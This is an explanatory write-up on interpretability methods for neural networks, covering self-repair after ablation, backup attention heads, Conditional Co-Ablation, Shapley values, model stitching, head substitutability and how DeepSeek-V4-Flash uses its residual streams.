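A result that passes all these checks can still understate how much the intact network uses a pathway, because later layers may compensate for its removal within the same run.

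## What if the network compensates for what was removed?

When we ablate a component, later layers receive altered activations, and their outputs sometimes change in a way that restores part of the original prediction. Researchers call this self-repair. It can make the damage from an ablation much smaller than the component's contribution to the intact model.

To measure self-repair, we compare a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is the change in the output when we remove what the component writes but hold every other component at its original value. The total effect is the change when later components can respond, which is what an ordinary ablation measures. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0.1, later components have made up for 90% of the loss. Someone who ran only the ablation could mistake this active head for an idle one. The damages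 used to compute recovery scores are also total effects, so they already include any repair by later layers.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known case in GPT-2 small's name task. Three heads, which it calls "name movers", copy the right name to the output. When these heads are removed, eight backup heads take over much of the copying.

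*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured this shift in detail. It split the margin, the logit difference between the two names, into the heads' direct contributions:

| Source | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Whole margin, including parts other than heads | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The name movers contributed 2.52 directly to the margin, but ablating them lowered it by only 0.28. The rest of the model made up for 89% of the loss.

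The eight backups account for only about half of this repair. Their contribution rose by 1.11, while the other 133 heads' contribution rose by 1.17. Some of those 133 heads suppress the right name in the intact model, and they probably suppress it less when the name movers no longer promote it.

### The hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 had learned to keep backups because its training used dropout. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that had no dropout in training. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a certain player plays, and followed three steps:

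1. Run the model and compute each layer's direct effect on the logit of the token the model favours.
2. Run it again, replacing the output of one attention layer with that layer's output on another prompt. Repeat this with 15 other prompts.
3. Compute the direct effects of the later layers again and add up the changes.

"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" gives examples in which ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute much more, while most other attention layers hardly changed. This response is called the hydra effect. It was strongest when middle layers were ablated, with later layers restoring about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it, though dropout may still encourage self-repair in GPT-2.

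Only part of this 70% comes from backups. Late feed-forward layers often lower the logit of the favoured token, and they lower it less when an earlier attention layer no longer raises it. McGrath and colleagues call this behaviour "erasure".

A small example shows the difference. Suppose head A adds 1 to a logit.

- **Erasure:** a later layer E subtracts 70% of whatever A added. The intact output is 0.3, and ablating A lowers it to 0.
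- **Backup:** a later head B adds 0.7, but only if A is missing. The intact output is 1, and ablating A lowers it to 0.7.

In both networks, A has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0.3, but only B, not E, can perform A's function. Ablating A and E together causes damage of 0.3, the same as ablating A alone. Ablating A and B together causes damage of 1.

The study's highest figure was at layer 23 of 32, where compensation by later layers explained 92% of the variance in how the network changed after an ablation. But almost all of the response at that layer came from feed-forward layers erasing less, so the 92% is little evidence of backups.

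### Repair without a backup

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) later found, in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, that layers also counteract one another without ablation. They compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution partly opposed the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the pattern.

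To test whether a layer responds directly to its predecessor, Patrawala and colleagues varied the predecessor's contribution from zero to twice its normal size. The layer's opposition to the contribution grew almost linearly with the contribution's size. When they removed the contribution entirely, the layer tended to write in the missing direction instead, most strongly in the early layers. They caution that such extreme changes don't occur in ordinary runs, and that this compensation may have a separate cause.

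They also approximated the next layer by a linear map, which cancelled some directions of the previous layer's output almost completely and amplified others by about half. If the next layer always cancels a direction, ablating the layer that writes it may do little lasting damage, even though that layer writes it on every run.

Normalisation can also cause self-repair, as Rushing and Nanda found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). If an ablation makes the residual stream smaller, the final normalisation before the logits gives the remaining contributions more weight, even if no other component changes its output. They also identified reduced erasure as a mechanism.

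### A dormant backup or an active copy?

When several components can do the same work, the spare may be a dormant backup, which acts only after damage, or an active copy, which always contributes. Suppose the correct output is 1 and component P writes 1. In one network, component Q is a dormant backup that writes 0 while P is present and 1 when P is missing. In another, Q is an active copy that always writes 1, and the next layer caps the sum at 1.

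| Measurement | Dormant backup | Active copy |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from ablating P | 0 | 0 |
| Damage from ablating Q | 0 | 0 |
| Damage from ablating both | 1 | 1 |
| Q's output before and after ablating P | 0, then 1 | 1, then 1 |
| Damage from ablating P with Q frozen | 1 | 0 |

The single and joint ablations give the same results for both networks, so they can't tell the networks apart. Freezing Q at its output from the intact run can, because Q then can't respond to the loss of P. A dormant backup stays at 0, while an active copy keeps supplying the answer.

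*Conditional Co-Ablation* ran this test on GPT-2 small. With the name movers ablated, freezing the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model lowered the margin by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups respond to the damage. They also contribute to the margin in the intact model, so they aren't fully dormant before the ablation.

The backup heads respond gradually. With all the name movers present, ablating a single backup lowered the margin by 0.046 on average. The drop grew to 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102 with one, two and three name movers missing. For random heads, it stayed between 0.009 and 0.017. Scaling the name movers down in steps of a quarter also steadily increased the drop from ablating a backup.

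### Conditional Co-Ablation

Conditional Co-Ablation, or CoAx, uses this growth in importance to search for backups. The researcher supplies a set S of components already known to do the work, such as the three name movers. The method then has five steps:

1. Run the intact model and store its logits and probabilities.
2. Ablate each candidate head alone and record the shift in the logits.
3. Ablate all of S together and store the new logits.
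4. Keep S ablated, ablate each candidate as well, and record the further shift.
5. Subtract the size of the shift in step 2 from the size of the shift in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

CoAx measures the size of a shift with the same weighted variance that the additive benchmark uses. Because the weights always come from the intact model, a candidate scores exactly zero if its effect on the logits adds to that of S. CoAx therefore avoids the false signs of redundancy that KL divergence can give when the intact prediction is confident.

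The computation required grows in proportion to the number of candidates. GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the name movers, so scoring them takes 283 ablated runs over the prompts. With 48 prompts on one GPU, this took about 6 seconds, and scoring the 1,024 heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 6 minutes.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* evaluated the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

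| How the heads are ranked | AUC for the eight backups |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Correlation of activity with the name movers in the intact model | 0.93 |
| Growth in the ablation effect (CoAx) | 0.941 |
| Growth measured as a ratio instead of a difference | 0.984 |

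The ranking depends on which heads are missing as well as on how much damage their loss does. The researchers took 5,000 random sets of three heads and picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage, size of the logit shift and depth. The AUC fell to about 0.40 when they used these sets as S.

Despite the high AUC, CoAx's top eight heads included only four of the eight known backups. Some of the other four heads in the top eight may also contribute to the repair. Freezing CoAx's top eight lowered the margin by 0.90, more than freezing the known backups did.

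*Conditional Co-Ablation* also proves that a dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if we measure each component separately in the intact model. The two can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect. The proof doesn't rule out telling them apart by comparing components with each other, and the correlation with the name movers, which requires no ablation, did almost as well as CoAx.

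CoAx did better when the researchers ablated the name movers together with each method's top eight heads and compared the output with that from ablating the documented backups. The KL divergence between the two outputs was 0.17 for CoAx and 0.47 for the correlation method. *Conditional Co-Ablation* calls CoAx's result a close match, but CoAx's distance in the margin was 0.99, not much below the 1.24 for random heads.

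The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. CoAx scores correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the researchers started from an incomplete circuit for continuing repeated text. Adding the heads CoAx selected completed the circuit better than adding random heads in all eight models, but better than adding the next heads of the same type in only five.

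### When joint damage is smaller than the sum

In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) interpret two heads as redundant if removing both does less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. This reverses the usual reading. They studied a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collider experiments, by whether they came from a top quark. They zeroed six important heads in pairs and measured how much the logit difference between the two classes dropped.

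The single damages below follow from the sums they report. L0H1 means head 1 in layer 0, with both counts starting at 0.

| Pair | Single damages | Joint damage | Joint minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 and L0H2 | 1.51 and 0.73 | 0.73 | −1.51 |
| L1H3 and L1H0 | 1.50 and 0.74 | 0.74 | −1.50 |
| L1H3 and L1H1 | 1.50 and 0.64 | 0.64 | −1.50 |
| L1H0 and L1H1 | 0.74 and 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.74 |
| L0H1 and L3H3 | 1.51 and 0.54 | 1.73 | −0.33 |
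| L1H3 and L3H3 | 1.50 and 0.54 | 2.02 | −0.02 |

Compensation would make the single damages small and leave the joint damage large, which gives a positive difference. Rai and Ganguly nevertheless use it to explain the negative differences, saying that when one head is missing, the other carries a similar representation. Network E, which needs both of its streams, has a negative difference because its joint damage is 1 and its single damages add up to 2.

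The sign reverses if we restore components instead of removing them. If two full copies are missing, restoring either one recovers 1, and restoring both also recovers 1, which is less than the sum of 2. A joint effect smaller than the sum of the individual effects can therefore indicate redundancy when we restore components, but not when we remove them.

Another problem is that in each of the first four rows, where both heads are in the same layer, the joint damage equals the smaller single damage to within rounding. If these numbers were right, ablating L0H2 after L0H1 would undo half of the damage. It seems more likely that the code zeroed only one head when both were in the same layer. We can't confirm this from the published numbers, but we could by repeating the four joint ablations.

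Rai and Ganguly also point out that the heads in these pairs have similar average outputs, with cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.95. This similarity makes the pairs good candidates for a redundancy test, but it can't replace a valid joint ablation.

Two other explanations are possible for heads in different layers. One is serial dependence, in which one component feeds another. If A's signal reaches the output only through B, then ablating A, B or both does damage of 1 each time, even though neither can replace the other.

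The other explanation is saturation. If the output can fall by at most 1.5 and removing either of two heads alone lowers it by 1, removing both lowers it by 1.5 instead of 2. Saturation can also make the joint damage larger than the two separate effects added together, as in the example of the active copy, where the cap on the sum hides the loss of either component alone.

A simple limit on the output doesn't fit the jet results well. The last two pairs in the table have nearly equal sums of single damages, 2.06 and 2.04, but their joint damages fall short of those sums by 0.33 and 0.02.

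Serial dependence fits the data better. Among pairs in different layers, every shortfall above 0.2 involves L0H1. Rai and Ganguly also measured how much each head's output affects the later heads, and L0H1 had the strongest influence. To test this, we could ablate L0H1 while freezing the later heads at their intact outputs. If much of L0H1's effect passes through those heads, freezing them should reduce the damage.

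### Why pairs are not enough

Even a correct test of every pair can miss redundancy, because with three interchangeable copies of a stream, only ablating all three does any damage. CoAx would find the third copy if S contained the other two, but if S contained only one, both remaining copies would score zero.

To rule out such cases, we would have to ablate every subset of components. A set of n components has 2^n − 1 non-empty subsets. A four-stream model has only 15 per layer, and testing single streams and pairs covers ten of them. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10^43 subsets of all sizes.

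In *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used 448 images to test every way of keeping three, six or nine of the 12 heads in the last layer of an image classifier. They compared the best subsets with the heads that a standard gradient-based score rated most important individually.

| Heads kept | Subsets tested | KL divergence, best subset | KL divergence, individually most important heads |
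|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 12 | 220 | 0.081 | 0.212 |
| 6 of 12 | 924 | 0.013 | 0.051 |
| 9 of 12 | 220 | 0.003 | 0.014 |

The heads' individual importance was therefore a poor guide to which ones worked well together. Chen and colleagues describe the best subsets as an upper bound because they used the same divergence to search for subsets and to measure the search's success.

We can test a small group of suspected copies in fewer runs by ablating the whole group, then restoring one member at a time. If the members are full copies, each restoration undoes all the damage. This takes n + 1 runs for n members, plus n runs for the single ablations. It can still miss a group in which any two members are enough to undo the damage but one alone is not.

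### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, summarise the results for all subsets in one number per component. A component's Shapley value is the extra damage its removal causes when components are removed one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. The values add up to the damage from removing all the components.

If v(T) is the damage from ablating the set T, the value of component i is

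φ_i = sum over T of |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! × [v(T with i) − v(T)]

where T runs over all sets that don't contain i, including the empty set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of T come before i.

For example, suppose a network works if it has either stream 1 or both streams 2 and 3. Ablating any one stream does no damage. The network fails only when stream 1 and at least one other stream are missing.

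| Order of removal | Stream whose removal causes the failure |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values are 4/6 for stream 1 and 1/6 each for streams 2 and 3. They show that stream 1 matters most, although ablating any one stream alone had zero effect.

We can't try every order when there are many components, but we can estimate the values from a random sample of orders. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applied the idea to neural networks.

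A Shapley value measures how much a component contributes but doesn't show whether another component could replace it. Three very different networks can give the same values:

| Network | One stream ablated | Two ablated | Three ablated | Shapley value of each stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one stream is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Each stream contributes a third | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| All three streams are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

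The damage for each number of missing streams does distinguish them. A study that reports Shapley values should also report this damage, which can be calculated from the same runs.

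## Does similarity predict whether one component can replace another?

An ablation shows how well a network performs without a component. In a substitution experiment, we replace the component with something else and measure how much of the lost function returns. Whether similarity predicts the result depends partly on how much we adjust the substitute. For example, a pair of pathways can pass the test if we allow a trained linear map between them, but fail if we allow only a change of scale.

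### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, connects the early layers of one network (the sender) to the later layers of another (the receiver). Separately trained networks have no common coordinates, so a small trainable map, the stitch, joins the two parts. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, use this procedure:

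1. Freeze both trained networks.
2. Replace the receiver's early layers with the sender's, followed by the stitch.
3. Train only the stitch on the task.
4. Subtract the receiver's ordinary test error from that of the stitched network. The difference is the stitching penalty.

The stitch must be too simple to learn the task by itself. For transformers, it is a linear map applied to each token separately. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network into a trained image classifier and found a high penalty, especially at later layers.

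The penalty depends on which features the later layers use, whereas CKA does not. Suppose the receiver normally gets (10s, t) and outputs t. If we supply (10u, t) instead, the output is exact, even though the CKA between the two representations is 0.0001. If we supply (10s, u), no linear map can recover t, and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 1, even though CKA is 0.9999.

In trained networks too, one component could often replace another despite low CKA. Bansal and colleagues compared an image classifier trained on labels with one that had learned its features without them. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%.

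Stitching can also give different results depending on which network supplies the layers. Layers from a wide network improved a narrower one, but not the reverse. CKA can't show this difference because it gives the same score whichever network comes first.

### What a successful stitch shows

Suppose network A uses stream 1 but not stream 2, which is identical. If we connect stream 2 to A's later computation in place of stream 1, the stitching penalty is zero. This shows that A could use the information in stream 2, but not that it does.

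A successful stitch doesn't show that the sender and receiver use the same information about the input. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained some networks to classify images by digit shape and others by background colour. On images where shape and colour both indicated the right label, they could stitch the colour networks into a shape network without losing accuracy.

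Information about shape might still have leaked through the colour networks, so Smith and colleagues repeated the test with plain coloured images that contained no shapes. They fed these images to a colour network and stitched it into a classifier of grey digits. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every layer they tested, compared with 99.0% for the original classifier on grey digits.

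Smith and colleagues also replaced the sender's activations with random vectors that formed one cluster per class. When they stitched these vectors into an ImageNet classifier that normally had 76.1% accuracy, accuracy was 4.8% before the first block of layers, 96.6% before the third, and 100% before later blocks. They think stitching succeeds largely because the sender's activations are already well clustered, and accuracy fell when they added noise that made the clusters overlap.

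In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) had already found that late layers of a sender network could feed much earlier layers of a receiver network, and that the stitched network still had high accuracy. They suspected that the stitch produced representations that differed from the receiver's usual ones but gave similar results.

The tests with plain colours and noise depart from the usual procedure because they train the stitch on a task the receiver never learned. The test with both clues doesn't have this problem. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, since training may have missed a suitable map.

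One remedy is to train the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own activations, which *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) calls direct matching. Direct matching can be too strict. A stitch trained to turn (10u, t) into (10s, t) leaves 100 of the 101 units of variance unexplained, even if the next layer uses only t.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a different remedy, which is to train the stitch on artificial inputs and test it on ordinary images. For each training image, they start from noise and adjust it until the sender represents the result almost exactly as it represents the image. If the receiver responds to differences that the sender ignores, training on these inputs prepares the stitch poorly for ordinary images. In image classifiers, this method revealed differences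 that ordinary stitching had missed.

### What "functional" means in information theory

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines two representations as functionally similar for a task if neither adds information about the correct answer once we know the other. For representations Z1 and Z2 and answer Y, this means

I(Z2; Y | Z1) = I(Z1; Y | Z2) = 0

where I is the mutual information that remains after we know the variable behind the bar.

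"Functional" here refers to the predictions a representation could support with a suitable decoder, not to what a particular network does with it. The identical streams in network A are functionally similar in this sense, but they aren't functionally redundant, because A fails without stream 1. Colour and shape are also functionally similar when both always give the correct label, so Smith and colleagues' results don't contradict the definition.

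The paper connects the definition to stitching by fixing the receiver's later layers and the family of allowed stitches. The usable information that Z2 adds to Z1 is then

max(0, best stitched loss − ordinary loss)

where the loss is the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. If the receiver's ordinary loss is 0.20 and the best stitch gives 0.35, its own representation supplies 0.15 units of usable information that the sender's does not. Training a stitch therefore estimates conditional usable information, and a badly trained stitch makes the estimate too high.

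The theory also explains why stitching is asymmetric. A layer maps its own input to its output, but there may be no map back, because the layer may have discarded information. The paper's score is therefore the lower of the two accuracy ratios from stitching in both directions. Across 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image models, the difference between the two directions was often near zero but sometimes large.

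The paper also proves that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. Two representations are representationally similar, in the paper's sense, if they hold the same information about the whole input. They must then support equally well any task whose answer follows from the input. But two representations can be functionally similar on a task without being representationally similar, because both can keep the answer while discarding different details of the input.

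With a restricted family of maps, the guarantee holds only if an allowed map can turn each representation exactly into the other. A high similarity score is not enough. For example, (10s, t) and (10s, u) each explain 99% of the other's variance, but only the first contains t. In the paper's experiments, the probability of high functional similarity approached 1 only as the representational similarity score approached 1.

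A CKA of exactly 1 meets the condition if rotations and rescaling are allowed. But a hyper-connected model's read map can't undo a rotation, so streams that hold (s, t) and (t, −s) would pass a stitching test but fail as direct replacements for each other. The experiments covered only supervised image models, not transformers.

### Replacing one attention head with another

Chen and colleagues test replacement inside a single network, without a trained map. Their measure, Conditional Functional Substitutability (CFS), compares two heads in the same layer on one input:

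1. Remove head i and measure the KL divergence from the intact output. This is D_drop.
2. Keep head i at zero and multiply head j's output by a factor α.
3. Find the α that gives the smallest divergence, D*.
4. Compute the share of the damage that the rescaling undoes:

S = 1 − D*/D_drop

If removing head i causes a divergence of 0.010 and the best rescaling of head j lowers it to 0.006, S is 0.4. The main experiments searched values of α between 0 and 3. Setting α to 1 leaves head j unchanged, so S can't be negative if the search includes 1.

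CFS resembles ablation and rescue, but rescue leaves the remaining pathway unchanged, while CFS can make it stronger or weaker. We can see the difference by applying CFS to small networks with two identical streams and measuring damage as mean squared error.

| Network | S for replacing stream 1 with stream 2 | S for replacing stream 2 with stream 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A: reads stream 1 only | 0 | Undefined |
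| B: averages both streams | 1 | 1 |
| C: reads stream 1, falls back on stream 2 | Undefined | Undefined |
| E: needs both streams | 0 | 0 |

Network B isn't redundant in the ablation sense, but it gets a perfect score because doubling either stream makes up for the loss of the other. Network C has a true backup but gets no score, because removing one stream does no damage, so D_drop is zero. Chen and colleagues exclude cases in which D_drop is 0.00001 or less. CFS therefore can't score a head when self-repair hides almost all the damage from removing it.

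### How much recovery is meaningful?

Chen and colleagues tested heads from 12 layers of an image transformer on 12 images, with five candidate substitutes for each head. With the best factor for each image, the best candidate recovered 37% of the damage on average. But candidates chosen at random, or by simpler rules such as distance or importance, recovered 20–26%, so an S of 0.2 is weak evidence of a special relation between two heads.

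Unrelated heads can get high scores. Suppose only two classes are plausible for an image, so the output depends on the difference between two logits. If removing head i lowers this difference by 1, we can restore it by tripling a head that contributes 0.5. We can also restore it by switching off a head that contributes −1, so that head gets an S of 1 even though its effect was the opposite of head i's.

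When more classes are plausible, the quadratic formula for small logit shifts gives a similar result. As in the additive benchmark, let u and v be the logit shifts from removing heads i and j, and ρ their correlation. Multiplying head j by α shifts the logits by (1 − α)v, so the total shift is u + (1 − α)v. The best α leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the damage. Therefore

S ≈ ρ²

as long as the best α lies in the range searched. Squaring removes the sign, so strongly opposed heads score as high as strongly aligned ones. Reporting the best factors would separate these cases, because α is above 1 for aligned heads and below 1 for opposed ones.

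The best factor also depends on the image. For a fixed substitute, choosing a separate factor for each image raised recovery from 0.15% to 21.9%. Finding that factor requires the intact output, so the result shows what an experimenter could achieve, not how the network would respond to losing the head.

### Similarity between heads

For each head and image, Chen and colleagues ranked the five candidates by S and by several measures that take less compute. They averaged the rank correlations over 861 such comparisons.

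| Measure used to rank the candidates | Average rank correlation with S |
|---|---|
| Taylor importance | 0.2386 |
| Similarity of attention maps | 0.0175 |
| Cosine similarity of the heads' contributions | 0.0087 |
| Closeness of the heads' contributions | 0.0003 |
| Cosine similarity of the heads' parameters | −0.0050 |
| Size of the candidate's contribution | −0.0128 |

A head's contribution is the vector it adds to the residual stream. Taylor importance uses the gradient to estimate how much the loss would change if that contribution were switched off. It predicted S better than any similarity measure did, even though it doesn't compare two heads.

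If the rankings were unrelated and the comparisons independent, the average correlation would have a standard error of about 0.017. None of the similarity measures has an average correlation clearly distinguishable from zero. Similarity could still predict replacement, though. If both aligned and opposed heads make good substitutes, S could be high at both ends of the cosine scale and the rank correlation could still be near zero. Repeating the test with the absolute value of the cosine would check for this pattern.

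The result is also weak evidence about near-copies, which may have been rare among the candidates. If two heads write exactly the same vector, doubling one after removing the other restores their sum, so S must be 1. As in the theory of usable information, similarity guarantees replacement only when it is perfect.

### Different inputs, directions and combinations

The best substitute for a head often changes from one image to the next. Across 32 images, the most common choice was best for a median of only 31.25% of them. If the best of the five candidates were random for each image, that figure would be about 29%. But the choice is partly stable when the same image is altered. For a typical image, the best substitute stayed the same for 83.3% of heads after a mild colour change and 50.0% after a horizontal flip, compared with 16.7% between different images.

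S also depends on direction. Across 5,760 pairs of heads, the median difference between the two directions was 0.0785, and a quarter of the differences were above 0.1767. Strongly one-sided pairs were uncommon. In 3.94% of pairs, S was above 0.10 in one direction and zero or less in the other, and 1.62% had a score above 0.25 in one direction and none in the other.

A median difference of 0.0785 is sizable compared with the 0.20–0.26 that ordinary candidates recover, though it is small on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of it may come from the limit on α. Suppose two heads push the logits in the same direction, but head i's effect is five times as large. Head i can replace head j if its output is multiplied by 1.2, while head j's output would have to be multiplied by 6 to replace head i. If α is limited to 3, head j can undo only 64% of the damage from removing head i, according to the quadratic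 formula.

Even when separate pairs of heads score highly, we may not be able to remove several heads together. In network B, each stream can replace the other, but nothing remains if we remove both. Chen and colleagues found a sign of this in practice when they trained a small model to choose which heads to keep for each image. Adding examples of joint removal to its training lowered the divergence from the intact output by a further 2% when it kept three of 12 heads, 11% when it kept six and 20% when it kept nine. The improvement was clear for six and nine heads but borderline for three.

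### Removing whole layers

Similarity gives better guidance in Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, which studies whole layers of language models. Kim and Lim compare CKA with coordination, a measure of how much one layer's output changes what a later layer computes. If layer j adds g_j(h) to a residual stream h, its coordination with an earlier layer i is the size of

g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

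divided by the size of layer j's actual output, g_j(h + g_i(h)). The result is zero if layer j adds the same vector whether or not layer i has acted.

Kim and Lim measured CKA and coordination between pairs of layers in five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B. In all seven models, pairs with higher CKA tended to have weaker coordination, with rank correlations from −0.19 to −0.66. They then removed the block of two, three or four consecutive layers with either the highest CKA or the lowest coordination.

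In 10 of the 15 comparisons on Pythia, removing one chosen block or the other gave perplexities within 8% of each other. The two blocks overlapped in six comparisons and were identical in only one, so removing different layers often had a similar effect on perplexity. Removing the high-CKA block raised perplexity less in 12 comparisons. In Pythia-1B, the same two-layer block had both the lowest coordination and the lowest CKA, and removing it raised perplexity from 30.4 to 233.1, so layers that interact weakly can still be important individually.

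CKA was much less useful for Amber-7B. A good guide to which blocks can be removed would have a clearly negative rank correlation with perplexity after removal, but CKA's correlations were +0.18, +0.01 and −0.07 for the three block sizes. Removing the two-layer block with the highest CKA raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the one with the lowest CKA raised it to 26.9.

High similarity didn't make removal safe in Pythia either. In the largest Pythia model, removing the two-layer block with the highest CKA raised perplexity from 19.3 to 32.4. This was a smaller increase than from removing other blocks, but large enough that the layers were clearly not redundant.

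The study of layers reaches a less negative conclusion about similarity than the study of heads, partly because the two test different things. Successive layers edit the same residual stream. If a layer adds little, the stream is similar before and after it, and removing the layer is likely to do less damage. CKA between neighbouring layers therefore gives some indication of how large the edit is. Similarity between two parallel heads compares two separate edits and doesn't show how large either one is.

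The two experiments also measure different outcomes. Perplexity after removal partly reflects the size of a layer's effect, which varies greatly between early and late layers. S divides by the damage from removing the head, so predicting the size of that damage doesn't help to predict S. Kim and Lim also average over a text dataset, while Chen and colleagues rank five candidates separately for each image. When Kim and Lim remove a block, the skip path carries the stream past the gap, so no other layer has to replace it. The head experiment is closer to the case of parallel pathways, where we want to know whether one can replace the other.

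## How do other multi-stream models use their streams?

Peng and colleagues' recovery scores come from one small, lightly trained model. In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues examined a much larger one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It has 284 billion parameters, uses 13 billion of them for each token, and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. Each of its 43 layers has an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer, so the model reads from and writes to its four streams at 86 sites.

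### How many streams does a layer use?

Zhao and colleagues summarise the read weights at each site by an effective stream count. For each text, they divide every token's four weights by their sum and average the resulting shares over the tokens. If p_j is the average share of stream j, the count is

n_eff = 1 / (p_1² + p_2² + p_3² + p_4²)

The count is 4 when four streams have equal shares and 1 when a single stream carries the whole load. The same formula applies to the write weights. Averaged over the sites, the count is 1.998 for reading and 1.775 for writing. The medians are lower, at 1.876 and 1.542, because some sites spread their weights across more streams and raise the averages.

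The count can be 2 even when all four streams are in use. Shares of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 give exactly 2, but shares of 0.68, 0.14, 0.09 and 0.09 also give about 2, even though the two weakest streams carry 18% of the load. The count also ignores activation size. A stream with a small read weight can still supply much of a layer's input if its activations are large.

Averaging over tokens could also produce a count of 2 if half the tokens used only one stream and the other half used only another. To check, Zhao and colleagues measured the share of tokens in a text that have their largest weight on the same stream. The average was 87.1% for reading and 90.5% for writing, so at most sites the same stream has the largest weight for nearly all tokens.

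The most heavily read stream changes with depth. In layers 0 to 21, stream 0 or 1 has the largest read weight at 32 of 44 sites. In layers 22 to 42, stream 2 or 3 has it at 36 of 42. An average over all layers would hide this change. It happens in blocks, since neighbouring layers read most from the same stream in 62.5% of cases. At 38.4% of sites, the sublayer writes mainly to a different stream from the one it mainly reads. By contrast, *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) found that a single stream dominated in much smaller hyper-connected models.

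The streams in DeepSeek-V4-Flash also differ in content. They start as copies, but from layer 1 onward their average cosine similarity is 0.404 overall and between 0.235 and 0.564 at every site. The most similar pair, streams 1 and 2, averages 0.560 after layer 0, and the least similar, streams 0 and 3, averages 0.288. These values rule out near-copies, but they don't show whether the model needs all four streams.

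### Cutting the weakest routes

To find out how much the small weights matter, Zhao and colleagues kept only the largest two or three of the four read weights for every token at every site. They set the rest to zero and scaled up the remaining weights to preserve the total, which makes it less likely that a change in the size of the layer's input counts as damage. For example, with weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, keeping three means dropping the last and dividing the others by 0.98. They did the same to the write weights in separate runs, and also replaced the residual mixers.

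They measured perplexity on web text and accuracy on six tasks, including MMLU and GSM8K. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K has school maths problems for which the model must write out a solution.

| Change to the model | Rise in perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.44 | 95.75 | 84.22 |
| Three read routes per token | 2.4% | 85.07 | 94.39 | 83.84 |
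| Three write routes per token | 2.7% | 85.37 | 94.77 | 84.17 |
| Two read routes per token | 12.1% | 81.66 | 91.81 | 81.30 |
| Two write routes per token | 14.0% | 85.41 | 58.15 | 77.63 |
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | 1.9% | 85.41 | 94.69 | 84.26 |
| No mixing in layers 0–21 | 41.4% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| No mixing in any layer | 42.3% | 79.90 | 91.21 | 80.94 |
| Mixers in layers 0–21 fixed at their averages | 0.2% | 85.14 | 94.39 | 83.98 |

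The model loses little without the weakest route at each site, but it clearly needs more than two routes. With only two write routes, the damage depends almost entirely on the task. GSM8K falls by 37.6 points and MMLU by only 0.03. The six-task average drops by 6.59 points, and GSM8K accounts for 6.27 of them.

Whether the read or the write routes look more dispensable depends on the task. On the five tasks other than GSM8K, keeping only two read routes lowers scores by an average of 2.7 points, while keeping only two write routes lowers them by 0.4. On GSM8K, keeping only two write routes lowers the score almost ten times as much as keeping only two read routes. A researcher who tested only multiple-choice tasks would conclude that two write routes are nearly enough.

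Errors have more chances to build up in a written solution than in a multiple-choice answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because cutting to two read routes raises perplexity almost as much but lowers GSM8K by only 3.9 points. Perplexity is also a poor guide to task performance here. Removing all the mixing raises it three times as much as keeping only two write routes, but lowers the six-task average only half as much.

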